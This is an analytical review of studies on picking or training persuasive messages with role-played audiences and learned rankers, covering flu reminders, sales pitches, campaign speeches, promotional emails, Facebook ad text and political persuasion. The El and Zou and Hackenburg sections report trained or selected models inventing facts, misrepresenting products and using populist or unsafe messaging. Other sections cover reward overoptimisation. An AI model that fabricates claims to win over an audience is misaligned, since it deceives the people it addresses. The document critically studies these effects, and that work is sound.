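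GPT-4 carried out every step. It first gave four pieces of advice for the situation, three conventional and one deliberately unorthodox. It then wrote three messages for each piece of advice and three for each of the six possible pairs, for a total of 30. Finally, it listed the audiences that mattered to the speaker's goal, weighted them by importance and role-played each one.

The simulated audiences compared messages two at a time, because models often can't distinguish similar texts when grading them one by one. A message earned a point for every rival it beat and half a point for every tie. Thirty messages make 435 pairs, and each audience judged every pair three times, at a cost of about $15. In this form, the method suits small searches, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of messages. With 1,000 messages, there would be 499,500 pairs.

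Liu and colleagues also had people rate all 30 messages, including the rejected ones, so we can calculate the edge. Each message received about 20 ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant the message neither helped nor hurt the speaker's goal. In all, 652 people in the United Kingdom took part.

| Situation | Average of the 30 messages | Simulated winner | Edge | Highest-rated message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
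| Plane crash | 6.03 | 7.95 | 1.92 | 7.95 |
| Phone launch | 6.03 | 7.05 | 1.02 | 7.05 |
| Bargaining | 5.95 | 5.85 | −0.10 | 7.20 |
| Barista | 4.08 | 5.40 | 1.32 | 6.25 |
| Sharing a secret | 5.36 | 5.55 | 0.19 | 7.30 |
| Dating profile | 5.41 | 5.05 | −0.36 | 6.50 |
| White lie on a date | 6.75 | 6.70 | −0.05 | 8.00 |
| Marital argument | 6.18 | 7.80 | 1.62 | 7.80 |

The average edge is 0.70 points. Always picking the highest-rated message would have gained 1.53, so the simulated audiences captured about 45% of the possible gain. This is close to the 47% that the normal model gives for GPT-4 in survey megastudies. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the highest of 30 ratings is partly due to luck, while the simulated winner's rating isn't.

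Eight choices are too few to estimate the average edge precisely. Its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 1.4 points if the situations are treated as a random sample. The best evidence of skill is that the simulated winner matched the highest human rating in three of the eight situations, which random picks would do about once in 500 attempts.

The gain came from selection, not from the advice. The 30 messages averaged 5.72 across the eight situations, slightly below the 5.88 for messages GPT-4 wrote after reasoning about the situation. The messages that won in simulation averaged 6.42. Liu and colleagues write that their winner beat GPT-4's direct answer in every situation, but in their table it lost in the barista and dating-profile situations.

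The bargaining result shows how a simulated audience can go wrong. The message that won in simulation used the unorthodox advice to offer the artisan publicity on social media in exchange for a discount, but people rated messages with this advice lower on average than the others (5.56 versus 6.20).

If the simulator's errors were random, it would agree with people more often when one message was much better than the other. That happened with the phone launch, where agreement rose from 67% over all pairs to 96% over pairs at least 1.5 points apart. In the bargaining situation, agreement fell from 53% to 33%, although only 24 pairs were that far apart. This drop suggests that GPT-4 overrated a particular feature, as in the earlier example where the simulator gave extra points for guilt.

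When Liu and colleagues removed the advice to offer publicity, the method picked a message that people rated 6.60, compared with an average of 6.20 for the remaining candidates. But they already had the human ratings when they removed it, and someone using the method in practice would not. Banning unorthodox advice from the start would also have excluded advice that contributed to the highest-rated message in two of the eight situations.

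In the barista situation, the simulated audience judged 75% of pairs correctly when only one message used the unorthodox advice, but only 54% when neither did. It could tell the two kinds of message apart, but it did little better than chance at comparing ordinary messages with each other, and most of the health department's 25 flu texts would be ordinary.

### 153 messages built from parts

A search can also assemble messages from interchangeable parts. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Personalized Public Messaging* (Das, Bearfield and Mueller, 2025) did this with appeals for mask-wearing and social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic. The core appeal had 17 versions, from a plain request to a list of three local risk factors with national averages for comparison. A second part mentioned a similar county nearby, a similar county far away or no county. The last part described a county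 that had followed the rules and done well, described one that had not, or was left out. This gave 17 × 3 × 3 = 153 messages.

Das and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play five personas, from someone who actively resists health mandates to someone who follows them fully. Each persona chose the more persuasive message in each pair it was shown. The researchers sampled 4,250 of the 11,628 possible pairs and applied conjoint analysis, which estimates from such choices how much each part of a message adds to its appeal.

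They then recruited 2,040 people in the United States. Each person picked the persona description that fitted them best and made the same kind of choices. The main results were the same for real and simulated people: the core of the appeal mattered most, detailed statistics did better than a plain request, success stories did better than failures, and comparisons with other counties mattered little. Das and colleagues describe the rank correlations between the two sets of results as very strong for all five personas, but they report only a significance level, not the coefficients.

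The finding that the core mattered most is weaker than it sounds. Conjoint studies usually measure a part's importance by the gap between its best and worst versions, and that gap tends to be wider among 17 noisy estimates than among three. Even if no part had any influence and all the estimates were equally noisy, the core would get about half of the total importance. People and models could therefore agree on this result just because both were tested with the same design.

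Das and colleagues also did not compare the top-ranked message's effect on people with that of a random message from the 153. Their participants judged which message was more persuasive, and O'Keefe's review found such judgments to be a poor guide to which message works better. The study therefore supports using simulated people in place of test readers, at about $15 per persona instead of $1,200, but it does not estimate how much more the top-ranked message would change people's behavior than a random one would.

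The researchers tested only the COVID-19 messages on people. For a second set, about voting and road repairs, they relied on the similarity between the two simulations. But a simulator with the same tendencies in both settings would produce similar patterns whether or not people shared those tendencies.

The results also give a campaign little reason to write differently for each persona. All five groups of people strongly preferred the most detailed version of the core, so a campaign that followed the measured preferences would have used that version for everyone. In their discussion, Das and colleagues nevertheless advise giving only minimal information to people who resist mandates.

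### Training the writer on simulated choices

So far, the writing model has stayed the same while the search picked among its texts. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained the writing model itself on the choices of a role-played audience. The title is their name for competitive success that sacrifices honest or safe behaviour.

The experiments used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks. In the sales task, the model wrote a one-paragraph pitch from an Amazon product description. In the election task, it turned a candidate's biography into a short campaign speech, and in the social media task, it turned a news article into a post. The model was instructed to stay faithful to the source in all three tasks. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for evaluation.

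The audience consisted of 20 personas played by gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each persona came with a short biography, and some were fictional. One was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who wants to get back to her aunt and uncle. Training went as follows:

1. The writing model produced two messages from the same source, along with its reasoning for each.
2. Each persona read both messages, wrote down its thoughts and chose one.
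3. The message that most personas chose became a training example, and El and Zou discarded the other.

In rejection fine-tuning, the model simply learns to make the winning messages and the reasoning behind them more probable. Training reduces the loss

L = −average of log π(winning message | source),

where π is the probability that the model assigns. The second method, text feedback, adds a term for the audience's thoughts:

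L + (−average of the sum over 20 personas of log π(thoughts | source, both messages)).

A model trained this way also learns to predict why one persona found a pitch dull and another convincing. El and Zou hoped this would teach the model which parts of a message worked, since with a persona's choice alone it is rewarded or penalized for the whole message.

This training applies mild optimization pressure. If a model learned to reproduce the winning texts exactly and changed in no other way, its KL divergence from the original model would be log 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19, compared with 2.3 for choosing the best of 25 texts. The actual divergence may be larger, because fine-tuning can also change aspects of the writing that the audience never judged. Still, each model went through the examples only once, and El and Zou did not send the trained models' new messages back to the audience for further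 rounds.

### The test on 49 products

After Llama was trained with text feedback on the sales task, simulated buyers chose its pitches over those from the same model before training 55.9% of the time. The products were new to the model, but the buyers came from the same simulator used in training, so the result could still reflect preferences that real people don't share.

El and Zou therefore showed pitches for 49 products to people recruited online. For each product, participants saw one pitch from each version of the model in random order and said which would make them more likely to buy. After attention checks, 38 participants remained, 19 for each half of the products. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 answers, or 56.2%.

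In this test, training on a simulated audience made the pitches more appealing to people. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across ready-made interventions, because the training had changed what the model wrote.

The size of the advantage is less certain. El and Zou treated the 925 answers as independent, which gives a 95% interval of about 53 to 59%. But about 19 people answered about each product, and if one product had an unusually good trained pitch, most of them would have chosen it. If differences between products account for a tenth of the variation in answers, the interval widens to about 51 to 62%. If they account for a fifth, it widens to about 49 to 63%, which includes 50%, or no preference. Each participant also answered about 24 questions, which could widen the interval further.

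For the same reason, the close match between 55.9% and 56.2% is partly luck. A share of choices also depends on how consistently the judges choose, so even equal shares wouldn't show that the simulator measured the improvement correctly.

El and Zou trained two open models, covering 24 combinations of model, task, training method and audience, but people judged only one of these combinations. The judges saw no speeches or posts and bought nothing. A preference between two pitches for the same product may not carry over to a shop, where a buyer can leave without buying. In summary, one model kept its advantage on one task, in stated preferences, after a small amount of training.

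The test can't separate the two Goodhart accounts either. For that, people would have to judge models trained for more and more rounds.

### More invented claims

El and Zou also had GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, compare each message with its source to check whether the messages had become less honest. In the sales task, it looked for pitches likely to count as unfair or deceptive under American consumer law. The untrained model's pitch for one watch case did not mention the material, but the model trained with text feedback wrote that the case was silicone, which the product description did not mention.

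In the other two tasks, GPT-4o looked for numbers that were not in the source. El and Zou call this disinformation, though the check is narrower than the word suggests, because it misses false claims without numbers and flags correct numbers that come from elsewhere. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Simulated choices for the trained model | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
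|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Charged populist language became more common in the speeches of both models, and so did encouragement of unsafe behaviour in their posts.

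The paper's abstract can mislead readers because it pairs some gains with harms from different training runs. It reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from Llama with text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain with increases in disinformation and populism measured on Qwen. Only the social media figures all come from the same run. The gains and harms also aren't comparable, because the gains are percentage points above an even split and the harms are relative increases.

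In the run that people tested, misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, about three more pitches out of 1,024, which is too small an increase to rely on. GPT-4o graded the pitches three times. In two of those rounds it flagged 2.54% both before and after training, so the whole increase comes from the other round, in which it flagged 18 pitches before training and 28 after.

The wider pattern is more convincing, because misrepresentation rose in all four sales runs with the biographical personas and in all four when El and Zou replaced the biographies with profiles of age, sex, education, income and place of residence. However, runs that share a starting model are not fully independent. The clearest single case is Qwen on social media, where posts with unsupported numbers rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024.

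Other harms depended on the audience. With the demographic profiles, invented numbers in election speeches did not increase on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Even with the biographical audience, Llama's posts contained fewer unsupported numbers after training, although the audience liked the posts more.

El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between success and harm in eight of ten cases. Each case covers one model and one kind of harm, so each correlation uses at most three data points, the untrained model and its two trained versions. In the sales task, rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's misrepresentation rate from 0.91% to 1.43% but its success with simulated buyers by only 0.08 points, so whatever caused the extra misrepresentation did almost nothing to persuade them.

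### Losing persuasive effect and losing truthfulness

In the sales test, people preferred the trained pitches, as the simulated buyers had, so the training achieved the only goal that the score was meant to measure. The result would have been an example of Goodhart's law if people had rejected the pitches that simulated buyers preferred.

Whether an increase in false claims counts as a Goodhart effect depends on what the organisation wanted. Let V be a message's persuasive effect and D the amount of deception in it, and suppose the organisation's real goal is

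V − c × D,

where c is the weight it gives to honesty. For a seller who cares only about sales, c is zero and there is nothing to correct, at least until a regulator or an angry customer appears. A health department would set c high. For the department, even a score that measured V perfectly would be an incomplete proxy, and a search could raise it while making the department worse off. An invented claim that nine in ten neighbours have had the vaccine might send more residents to the clinic, and it would still be a lie from a public body.

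Testing on people can show that a message has become less persuasive, but it may completely miss that the message has become less truthful. A participant who reads that a watch case is silicone can no more check this than gpt-4o-mini could, and may like the pitch better because of it. Someone has to compare the message with the facts to catch the claim. El and Zou suggest that feedback from real users might reduce fabrication, because users can use outside knowledge and punish false claims. This would work better with buyers who have held the product than with those who have only read about it.

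The two losses may merge over a longer period. A buyer who discovers the false claim may return the case and distrust the next pitch, which would also lower V if the experimenter measured it a month later. Neither the simulated choice nor the survey question covered that period.

Deception also probably explains little of the gain in persuasion. GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of the trained Llama's sales pitches. If those pitches had won every simulated choice instead of half, they would have added 1.3 points to the trained model's share, compared with its total gain of 5.9 points. For Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation gives at most 2.4 points out of 7.5. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from messages that GPT-4o did not flag, though some of those may still have exaggerated in ways too vague to flag, such as the "high-quality materials" that another trained version promised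 for the watch case.

An organisation could therefore discard the flagged messages and keep most of what it gained with the simulated audience. Building the check into the training is riskier, because the model may learn to write false claims that the checker misses. El and Zou note that no single check covers every kind of misbehaviour. A department that trained a model this way would do well to have a person or a different model check the facts, and to keep that check out of the training.

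Heavier training could make the problem worse. The prosecutor in the simulated courtroom described earlier fabricated far more claims after training, but the juror was also simulated. In El and Zou's experiments, people never judged the posts with the clearest rise in unsupported numbers, and the pitches they did judge showed no reliable rise in misrepresentation. So neither study has shown that training on a simulated audience makes the same model both more persuasive to people and clearly less truthful.

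## Advertising texts selected by a model trained on past results

The people who judged messages written for role-played audiences rated them and said which they preferred, but no one recorded what they did afterwards. Advertising platforms record behaviour on a very large scale, and some have used these records to train predictors that score texts without role-playing a reader.

Models trained on past results are still relevant to simulated audiences, because in both cases someone ranks the candidates on an imperfect score and keeps the top ones. The trained models also have an advantage over role-played respondents, since they have learned from the kind of outcome they are meant to predict. If their top-scoring text can still do badly with people, it would be rash to send the text that an untested simulator scores highest.

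### Fifty promotional emails

The most detailed test comes from Meta. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 50 versions of a promotional email, sent to 5.1 million people. Humans wrote ten versions, and a language model wrote the other 40 with help from a learned predictor, called the ranker.

The ranker was a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned on the same advertiser's past A/B tests. It learned only from comparisons within a test, because open rates also vary with the season and the audience. It gives each text a score s, relative to a reference text, and predicts that text H will beat text L with probability

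1 / (1 + e^−(s(H) − s(L))).

This kind of training aims directly at telling rival texts apart, so the ranker can't do well just by recognising which campaigns are popular. Each AI-refined email came from a short search:

1. A general language model wrote five variants of a human-written text.
2. The ranker put them in order.
3. The language model read the ordered list, wrote a critique of what separated the top from the bottom, and used it to write five more variants.
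4. The ranker ordered all ten, and the top one went to human reviewers.

The researchers ran this search many times in parallel. They then tested the 50 emails in three batches. In the first batch, every email went to the same number of people. In the other two, they used Thompson sampling, which gives each email a share of recipients equal to its current probability of being the best.

The six emails with the highest open rates were all AI-refined, and the best of them had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human-written email. This gap is far too large to be noise. If the batches were equal in size, about 34,000 people received each email in the first batch, and even at an open rate of 2% the standard error would be only about 4% of that rate. In two further campaigns, the best AI-refined text beat the best human-written one by 46.7% for a push notification with 13 versions and by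 36.2% for another email with 32. Lee and colleagues report engagement such as opens, but not purchases.

The ranker did not find the winner by itself. Its top-scoring email finished 43rd of 50, below the average human-written one, and the email that won had been 19th in its ranking. Lee and colleagues do not give a rank correlation, but they count the successes at several cut-offs, which yields this breakdown:

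| Place in the ranker's order | Emails | Beat the average human email | Beat the best human email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 6–10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 11–20 | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 21–30 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| 31–50 | 20 | 6 | 1 |

The third column allows a rough estimate of the ranker's skill. If the six successes in the last row were spread evenly over places 31 to 50, the ranker scored an email that beat the human average above one that didn't in about 58% of pairs. A ranker with no skill would average 50%, with a standard error of 8 points. Under the normal model, 58% corresponds to a within-set correlation of about 0.2, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.5. The experiment is therefore compatible both with no skill among these 50 emails and with as much skill as GPT-4 showed in survey megastudies.

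### How much of this could be luck

Lee and colleagues conclude from the main experiment that AI-refined texts are concentrated among the best performers and that the ranker's top 30 includes most of the good texts. They don't compare either result with chance, but simple counting is enough to make that comparison.

Forty of the 50 emails were AI-refined. If it made no difference who wrote an email, the top six would all be AI-refined with probability

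(40/50) × (39/49) × (38/48) × (37/47) × (36/46) × (35/45) = 0.24.

That is about one time in four. The top ten contained eight AI-refined emails and two human ones, the same proportions as in the whole set.

The ranker's top 30 contained five of the six emails that beat the best human one, a recall of 83%. A random 30 of the 50 emails would contain at least five of those six 22% of the time. The top 30 also contained 16 of the 22 emails that beat the average human one, a recall of 73%. A random 30 would contain at least 16 of those 22 about 9% of the time.

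The 45.1% also compares the best of 40 emails with the best of 10. More attempts give a higher maximum even if the writers are equally good. If the emails' effects are normally distributed, the best of 40 is on average 0.62 standard deviations above the best of 10, so the size of this advantage depends on how much the effects varied.

The paper's figures for a simulation of the test imply that most emails had similar open rates. The researchers measured open rates in units of the average for human-written emails. With Thompson sampling, the simulated test lost 0.156 units per email sent compared with always sending the best text. This was 66% less than the loss from always sending the best human email, so that loss was about 0.46 units. The best AI-refined email's open rate was 45.1% above the best human email's, so the best human email's rate must have been about 0.46/0.451 = 1.02 units,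 only about 2% above the human average.

If the AI-refined emails had varied as little as the human ones, the extra attempts would have gained about 1%. But the emails may have included a few big successes among many that performed about equally. In that case, the chance of all the big successes falling among the 40 texts rather than the 10 is the 24% already calculated, regardless of the size of the gap.

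The pattern recurred in two further campaigns, which adds some evidence, but less than it seems to, because most of the texts there were also AI-refined. With 10 of 13 versions in one campaign and 25 of 32 in the other, the best text would be AI-refined 77% and 78% of the time by chance. Multiplying these by the earlier 24% gives about a 14% probability of the pattern occurring by chance in all three campaigns. Lee and colleagues also say that AI-refined texts filled the upper ranks in both further campaigns, which would lower this figure, but they give no counts.

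Another reply concerns the ranker's apparent lack of skill. Every AI-refined email had already beaten nine others on the ranker's score before it entered the test. Texts that have passed such a filter have similar scores, which leaves the ranker less to work with. If r is the correlation among all the texts generated, and the filter shrinks the standard deviation of the scores to a fraction u, the correlation among the survivors is

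r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²).

For the best of ten normal draws, u is 0.59, so a correlation of 0.47 among all the texts falls to 0.30 among those kept, and 0.27 falls to 0.16. These figures are only a guide, because they treat the parallel searches as draws from one pool and leave out the ten human emails. But they show that a ranker could help fill the slate with better emails and still look nearly useless at ranking the emails within it. With r = 0.27, keeping the best of ten would have raised the average email by about 0.4 standard deviations.

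The experiment cannot show whether the ranker contributed to these successes, because it included no AI texts written without it. The comparison between human and AI-refined emails measures the combined effect of the language model, the ranker, the critique step and the human review. A language model with no ranker might have done just as well. Including even ten emails written that way among the 50 would have begun to separate the ranker's effect from the language model's.

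### Choosing a slate instead of a winner

Lee and colleagues use the score to choose which texts to test in a human experiment, then pick the winner from the results. They do not recommend simply sending the top-scoring text. The chance of ending up with a strong text is the chance that the tested texts include one, multiplied by the chance that the experiment identifies it. Including a weak text wastes some traffic, but the experiment cannot identify a strong text that was left out because of its score.

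The simulation, which treats the measured open rates as the true ones, illustrates this. None of the ten highest-scoring AI-refined texts was better than the best human text, so a test of those ten and the ten human texts could not find a better one. When the test included the 30 highest-scoring AI-refined texts instead of ten, it nearly always found a better one after sending about 10,000 emails, or 250 per text. Thompson sampling was no better at finding a strong text than splitting the emails equally, but over 100,000 emails it reduced the average loss from 0.442 to 0.156 units per email.

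The same losses give a rough measure of how useful the score was. The ten highest-scoring AI-refined emails had an average open rate close to the human average. The average for the next 20 was higher by about 10% of the human average. Most of that difference probably comes from the few big successes, which were all outside the top ten.

The ranker's top 30 emails were clearly a better slate than its top ten, but it is less clear that the ranker chose better than chance. Six of the 50 emails beat the best human email. The ranker's top ten included none of the six, while a random ten would include at least one 76% of the time and a random 30 would do so 99.8% of the time. The ranker's top 30 did include the single best email, but a random 30 would do so 60% of the time.

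*Creative4U* (2025) includes the missing comparison, though it tested images instead of texts, on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. A model chose ten images for each set of advertisements, and the site's usual system then decided which of them each shopper saw. In month-long live tests, ten randomly chosen images performed worst. This supports using a trained model to choose the candidates, at least where an established system makes the final choice.

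The health department would find the plan harder to follow. The simulated email test needed only 250 people per text because a few emails were far ahead of the rest. The flu example needed about 11,700 people per group to detect an advantage of 1.85 percentage points. Testing 30 texts with groups that size would take about 350,000 residents. The department could test perhaps five, and a slate that small depends much more on the top of the ranking being right. The department would lose little by giving one or two of those places to texts drawn at random, and over several campaigns it could see whether the score was helping.

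### Facebook's advertisement writer

Meta has also trained a writing model directly on a learned predictor's scores. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, which suggests rewordings of an advertiser's text. It began as a version of Llama 2 that imitated good examples, and the researchers then used reinforcement learning to train it to write texts that a reward model scored highly. Those scores were based on past clicks, whereas El and Zou's sales model was trained on the choices of role-played buyers.

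The reward model learned from about 7 million pairs of advertisements that differed only in their main text. For pairs it had not seen, it picked the one with more clicks per view about 57% of the time. Under the normal model, this accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, but the recorded click rates were noisy. An advertisement with 2,000 views, the minimum to qualify, and a click rate of 3% would have about 60 clicks, so the standard error would be about 13% of the click rate. The recorded order of a pair must often have differed from the true order, so the reward model's true accuracy was probably above 57%.

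Training had to stop early because, after a certain point, the texts became irrelevant or repetitive even though the score kept rising. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to overoptimisation, the decline that earlier studies measured using a large reward model in place of people. They used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgments to choose which version of the writing model to release. They also penalised length because the writing model tended to produce longer and longer texts.

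The live test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and covered 34,849 American advertisers. Half received AdLlama, and half received the imitation model from which it had been trained. Across all the ads they created to get responses such as clicks and purchases, the AdLlama group's click rate was 6.7% higher (p = 0.03), or about 3.3% of views instead of 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% interval of 0.7% to 13% for the increase. Without adjustment for the advertisers' earlier results, the AdLlama group's total clicks were 3.44% of its total views, compared with 3.04% for the other group, a relative difference of 13%.

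This is the right comparison for a trained writer, because the control group used the same model before training. It shows that optimising for a learned score can improve what a large number of people do, if someone stops the training in time. The 6.7% gain is not directly comparable with the 45.1%, because it is an average over everything the advertisers ran, including advertisements for which they ignored the suggestions. The 45.1% compares the best text found in a human experiment with the best of ten human texts.

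Some of the gain may have come from giving Facebook's delivery system more versions to choose from, rather than from better writing. The system favours the versions that perform best, and advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their texts without creating more advertisements. Advertisers also chose which suggestions to use, so a person could reject a very strange text before any user saw it. The department would lose that protection if it sent a trained model's texts automatically.

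### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Clicks are a limited measure for a campaign that wants to change minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured opinions instead in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments with 76,977 British adults, language models tried to persuade people on 707 political issues in conversations of about seven replies.

In two of the experiments, a reward model selected replies for some of the persuaders. It was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn the persuader wrote 12 candidate replies, or 20 in the last experiment, and the person saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. Other participants talked with the same language model without this selection, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of selection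 on real people.

Selection added 2.32 points on a scale from 0 to 100 for open models with only general training in conversation. For models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which their developers had already trained extensively, it added 0.63 points on average, with no detectable effect in the first of the two experiments. In the version accepted by *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues put the effect of an unselected conversation at 7.3 points for the open models and 9.8 for the others, so selection increased persuasion by about 32% and 6%, respectively.

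They suggest that the extensively trained models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose between. This fits the formula for the expected edge, r × σ × m, because when σ, the real variation between replies, is small, even an accurate scorer adds little. The department could have the same problem if it asked one model for 25 flu texts and got 25 paraphrases.

The KL divergence from these choices adds up over a conversation. Picking the best of 12 replies adds about 1.6, so seven picks add about 11, as much as picking the best of some 160,000 texts. Persuasion still rose. A likely reason is that each reply was the best of only 12 ordinary ones, so the search never reached the rare texts that a single search through 160,000 would find.

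Selection also made the open models less accurate. The share of their factual claims rated as accurate fell by 2.22 points, based on a fact-checking model whose ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. By contrast, training the same models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points but did not make them significantly more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues' evidence mostly suggests that false claims were not what made the messages persuasive. When they told one model to use made-up information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but persuasion did not increase. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of filling messages with factual claims, since such messages were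 the most persuasive overall.

However, that explains only part of what the reward model did. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation, and the researchers estimate from their comparison of prompts that each extra claim is associated with 0.30 points of persuasion. If claims had the same effect here, they would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The reward model must also have selected for something else, and the department would want to know what before letting such a model choose its replies.

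### Why the top-scoring email may have finished 43rd

The result for the top-scoring email could come from regressional or extremal Goodhart. Under the regressional account, the ranker was weak and the email had a lucky score. The normal model gives the chance of such a result for rankers of different skill:

| Within-set correlation | Average finish of the top-scoring text of 50 | Chance of finishing 43rd or worse |
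|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25th or 26th | 16% |
| 0.20 | 19th | 8% |
| 0.27 | 17th | 5% |
| 0.47 | 12th | 1% |

If the correlation were 0.47, a finish of 43rd would be surprising. If it were 0.2, the value estimated from the ranker's successes, such a finish would happen about once in 13 campaigns. This is also only one result, and Lee and colleagues do not report how the top-scoring texts in their two other campaigns finished.

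The case for extremal failure rests on the emails ranked in the middle doing best, as an extremal account predicts. Of the ranker's top ten emails, 30% beat the human average, compared with 65% of the next 20 and 30% of the last 20. The top-scoring email was also selected more heavily than its rivals, because each AI-refined email was the best of ten and the highest-scoring of 40 such emails is the best of about 400.

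Small numbers make this shape unreliable. If all of the ranker's top 30 emails had the same chance of beating the human average, its top ten would include three successes or fewer about 8% of the time. An extremal effect would also be expected to concentrate failures at the very top, but three of the top five emails succeeded and none of the next five did.

Lee and colleagues' tests without human readers give better evidence that a longer search could go wrong. They let one ranker guide up to three rounds of rewriting, then scored the texts with a second ranker, trained on separate experiments. The figures are average gains over the first drafts:

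| Rounds of rewriting | Guiding ranker | Second ranker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 0.330 | 0.221 |
| 3 | 0.277 | 0.160 |

In the second round, the guiding ranker's score rose slightly while the second ranker's fell, a warning sign of overfitting that a second scorer can reveal. In the third round both scores fell. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation for that, because the loop was no longer improving even the score that guided it. Even the first round's improvement was modest in practical terms. It moved the median text to the 91st percentile of the first drafts on the second ranker's score, but that gain of 0.3 means only a predicted 57% chance of beating a first draft.

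Because of these results, the researchers stopped after one round in the live campaigns. The email that placed 43rd therefore came from the stage when both rankers still rated the texts as improving. However, both rankers were trained on similar advertising data, so they could have made the same mistake.

The regressional account is simpler and fits the 43rd-place finish well enough, so the extremal account needs more evidence. Some of that evidence probably already exists, since Meta tested 95 texts in the three campaigns. Plotting each text's score against its engagement rate would narrow the interval for the correlation to about ±0.2. The plot would also show how far the top-scoring email was above the others, which matters because extremal failure concerns unusual scores and a rank doesn't show how unusual a score is.

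More campaigns would show whether the top of the ranking is worse than the middle. A ranker with no skill would see its top choice finish 25th or 26th on average, so a clearly worse average would point to extremal failure. The finish in a single campaign varies by about 14 places, so it would take about 24 campaigns to distinguish a correlation of 0.27 from no skill. Each campaign should also send some readers texts from every round of rewriting, along with first drafts that the ranker rejected. The first drafts would show how much the ranker's selection helps, and the later rounds would show whether real readers start to respond less well in the round where the second ranker's scores begin to fall.

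## Headline and web page tests: correcting simulated results with human data

An organisation that has archived its past tests can also use them to correct a simulator. It runs the simulator on the old texts, works out a correction by comparing the simulated results with what people did, and applies that correction to new texts. Statisticians call this calibration. If it worked reliably, the health department could keep using an imperfect simulator without testing each new reminder on residents.

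### Question headlines at Upworthy

Between 2013 and 2015, the website Upworthy ran thousands of tests that showed each visitor one of several headlines for the same article, chosen at random. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) uses this archive to examine whether a language model's predictions could replace the visitors' clicks. Its main analysis covers 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not.

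The model, gpt-4o-mini, read each headline and predicted what share of typical Upworthy readers would click on it. It did this without playing a reader, and the prompt contained no reader profile. The researchers averaged ten predictions per headline. They also gave the model the first four words of 300 headlines. It did not reproduce the rest of any of them, so it was probably not recalling the archive.

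They then calibrated the predictions in three ways, always using tests other than the ones being predicted. One method fitted a straight line. The other two, random forests and boosted trees, combine many small decision trees and can follow a curve.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of a question on the click rate (percentage points) | Share of the human effect | Distance from the human effect (standard errors) |
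|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.116 | | |
| Raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% | 2.7 |
| Straight line | −0.056 | 48% | 2.3 |
| Boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% | 1.4 |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% | 1.2 |

The best estimate is that the random forest recovers two-thirds of the human effect, but the sampling error is large enough that the result is compatible with anything from about a sixth of the effect to all of it. This is weak support for Persson and colleagues' conclusion that the tree-based methods close the gap, which they base on the remaining difference being within sampling error.

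Spotify's company article *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* reports that the straight line was 3.8 standard errors from the human benchmark. That figure comes from a separate check in the paper of whether the calibrated click rates had the right average level in the most recent fifth of the tests. The straight line's estimate of the effect was off by 2.3 standard errors.

The raw predictions were too small here, whereas GPT-4 had exaggerated effects in survey experiments. Persson and colleagues blame random variation in the model's answers. That can't be the reason for the raw shortfall, because random variation does not systematically shrink the difference between two averages. It does flatten a calibration line. If θ is the model's average prediction for a headline, σ² is the variance of a single answer around it, and K is the number of answers averaged, a straight-line calibration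 recovers only the fraction

R = Var(θ) / (Var(θ) + σ²/K)

of the effect. When a single answer varies as much as the headlines' average predictions do, R is 0.5 with one answer and 0.91 with ten.

### Surrogacy and comparability

Calibration depends on two assumptions, which Persson and colleagues adapt from medical trials that measure a blood marker instead of the illness. W is the text a person receives, X is the person's background, Y* is the simulated answer, and Y is what the person actually does. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of".

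**Surrogacy** is the assumption that once we know a person's background (X) and the simulated answer (Y*), knowing which text they read (W) doesn't help us predict what they will do (Y). In notation, this is Y ⊥ W | X, Y*.

**Comparability** is the assumption that Y ⊥ P | X, Y*, where P marks whether a case belongs to the human data used for calibration or to the new simulation. Among cases with the same X and the same simulated answer Y*, the human answer Y must have the same distribution in both groups. The new cases must also fall within the range the human data cover.

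The calibration function μ(x, y*) is the average human outcome among people with background x and simulated answer y*. If both assumptions hold, a new text's effect on people is the average of μ with the text minus the average of μ without it.

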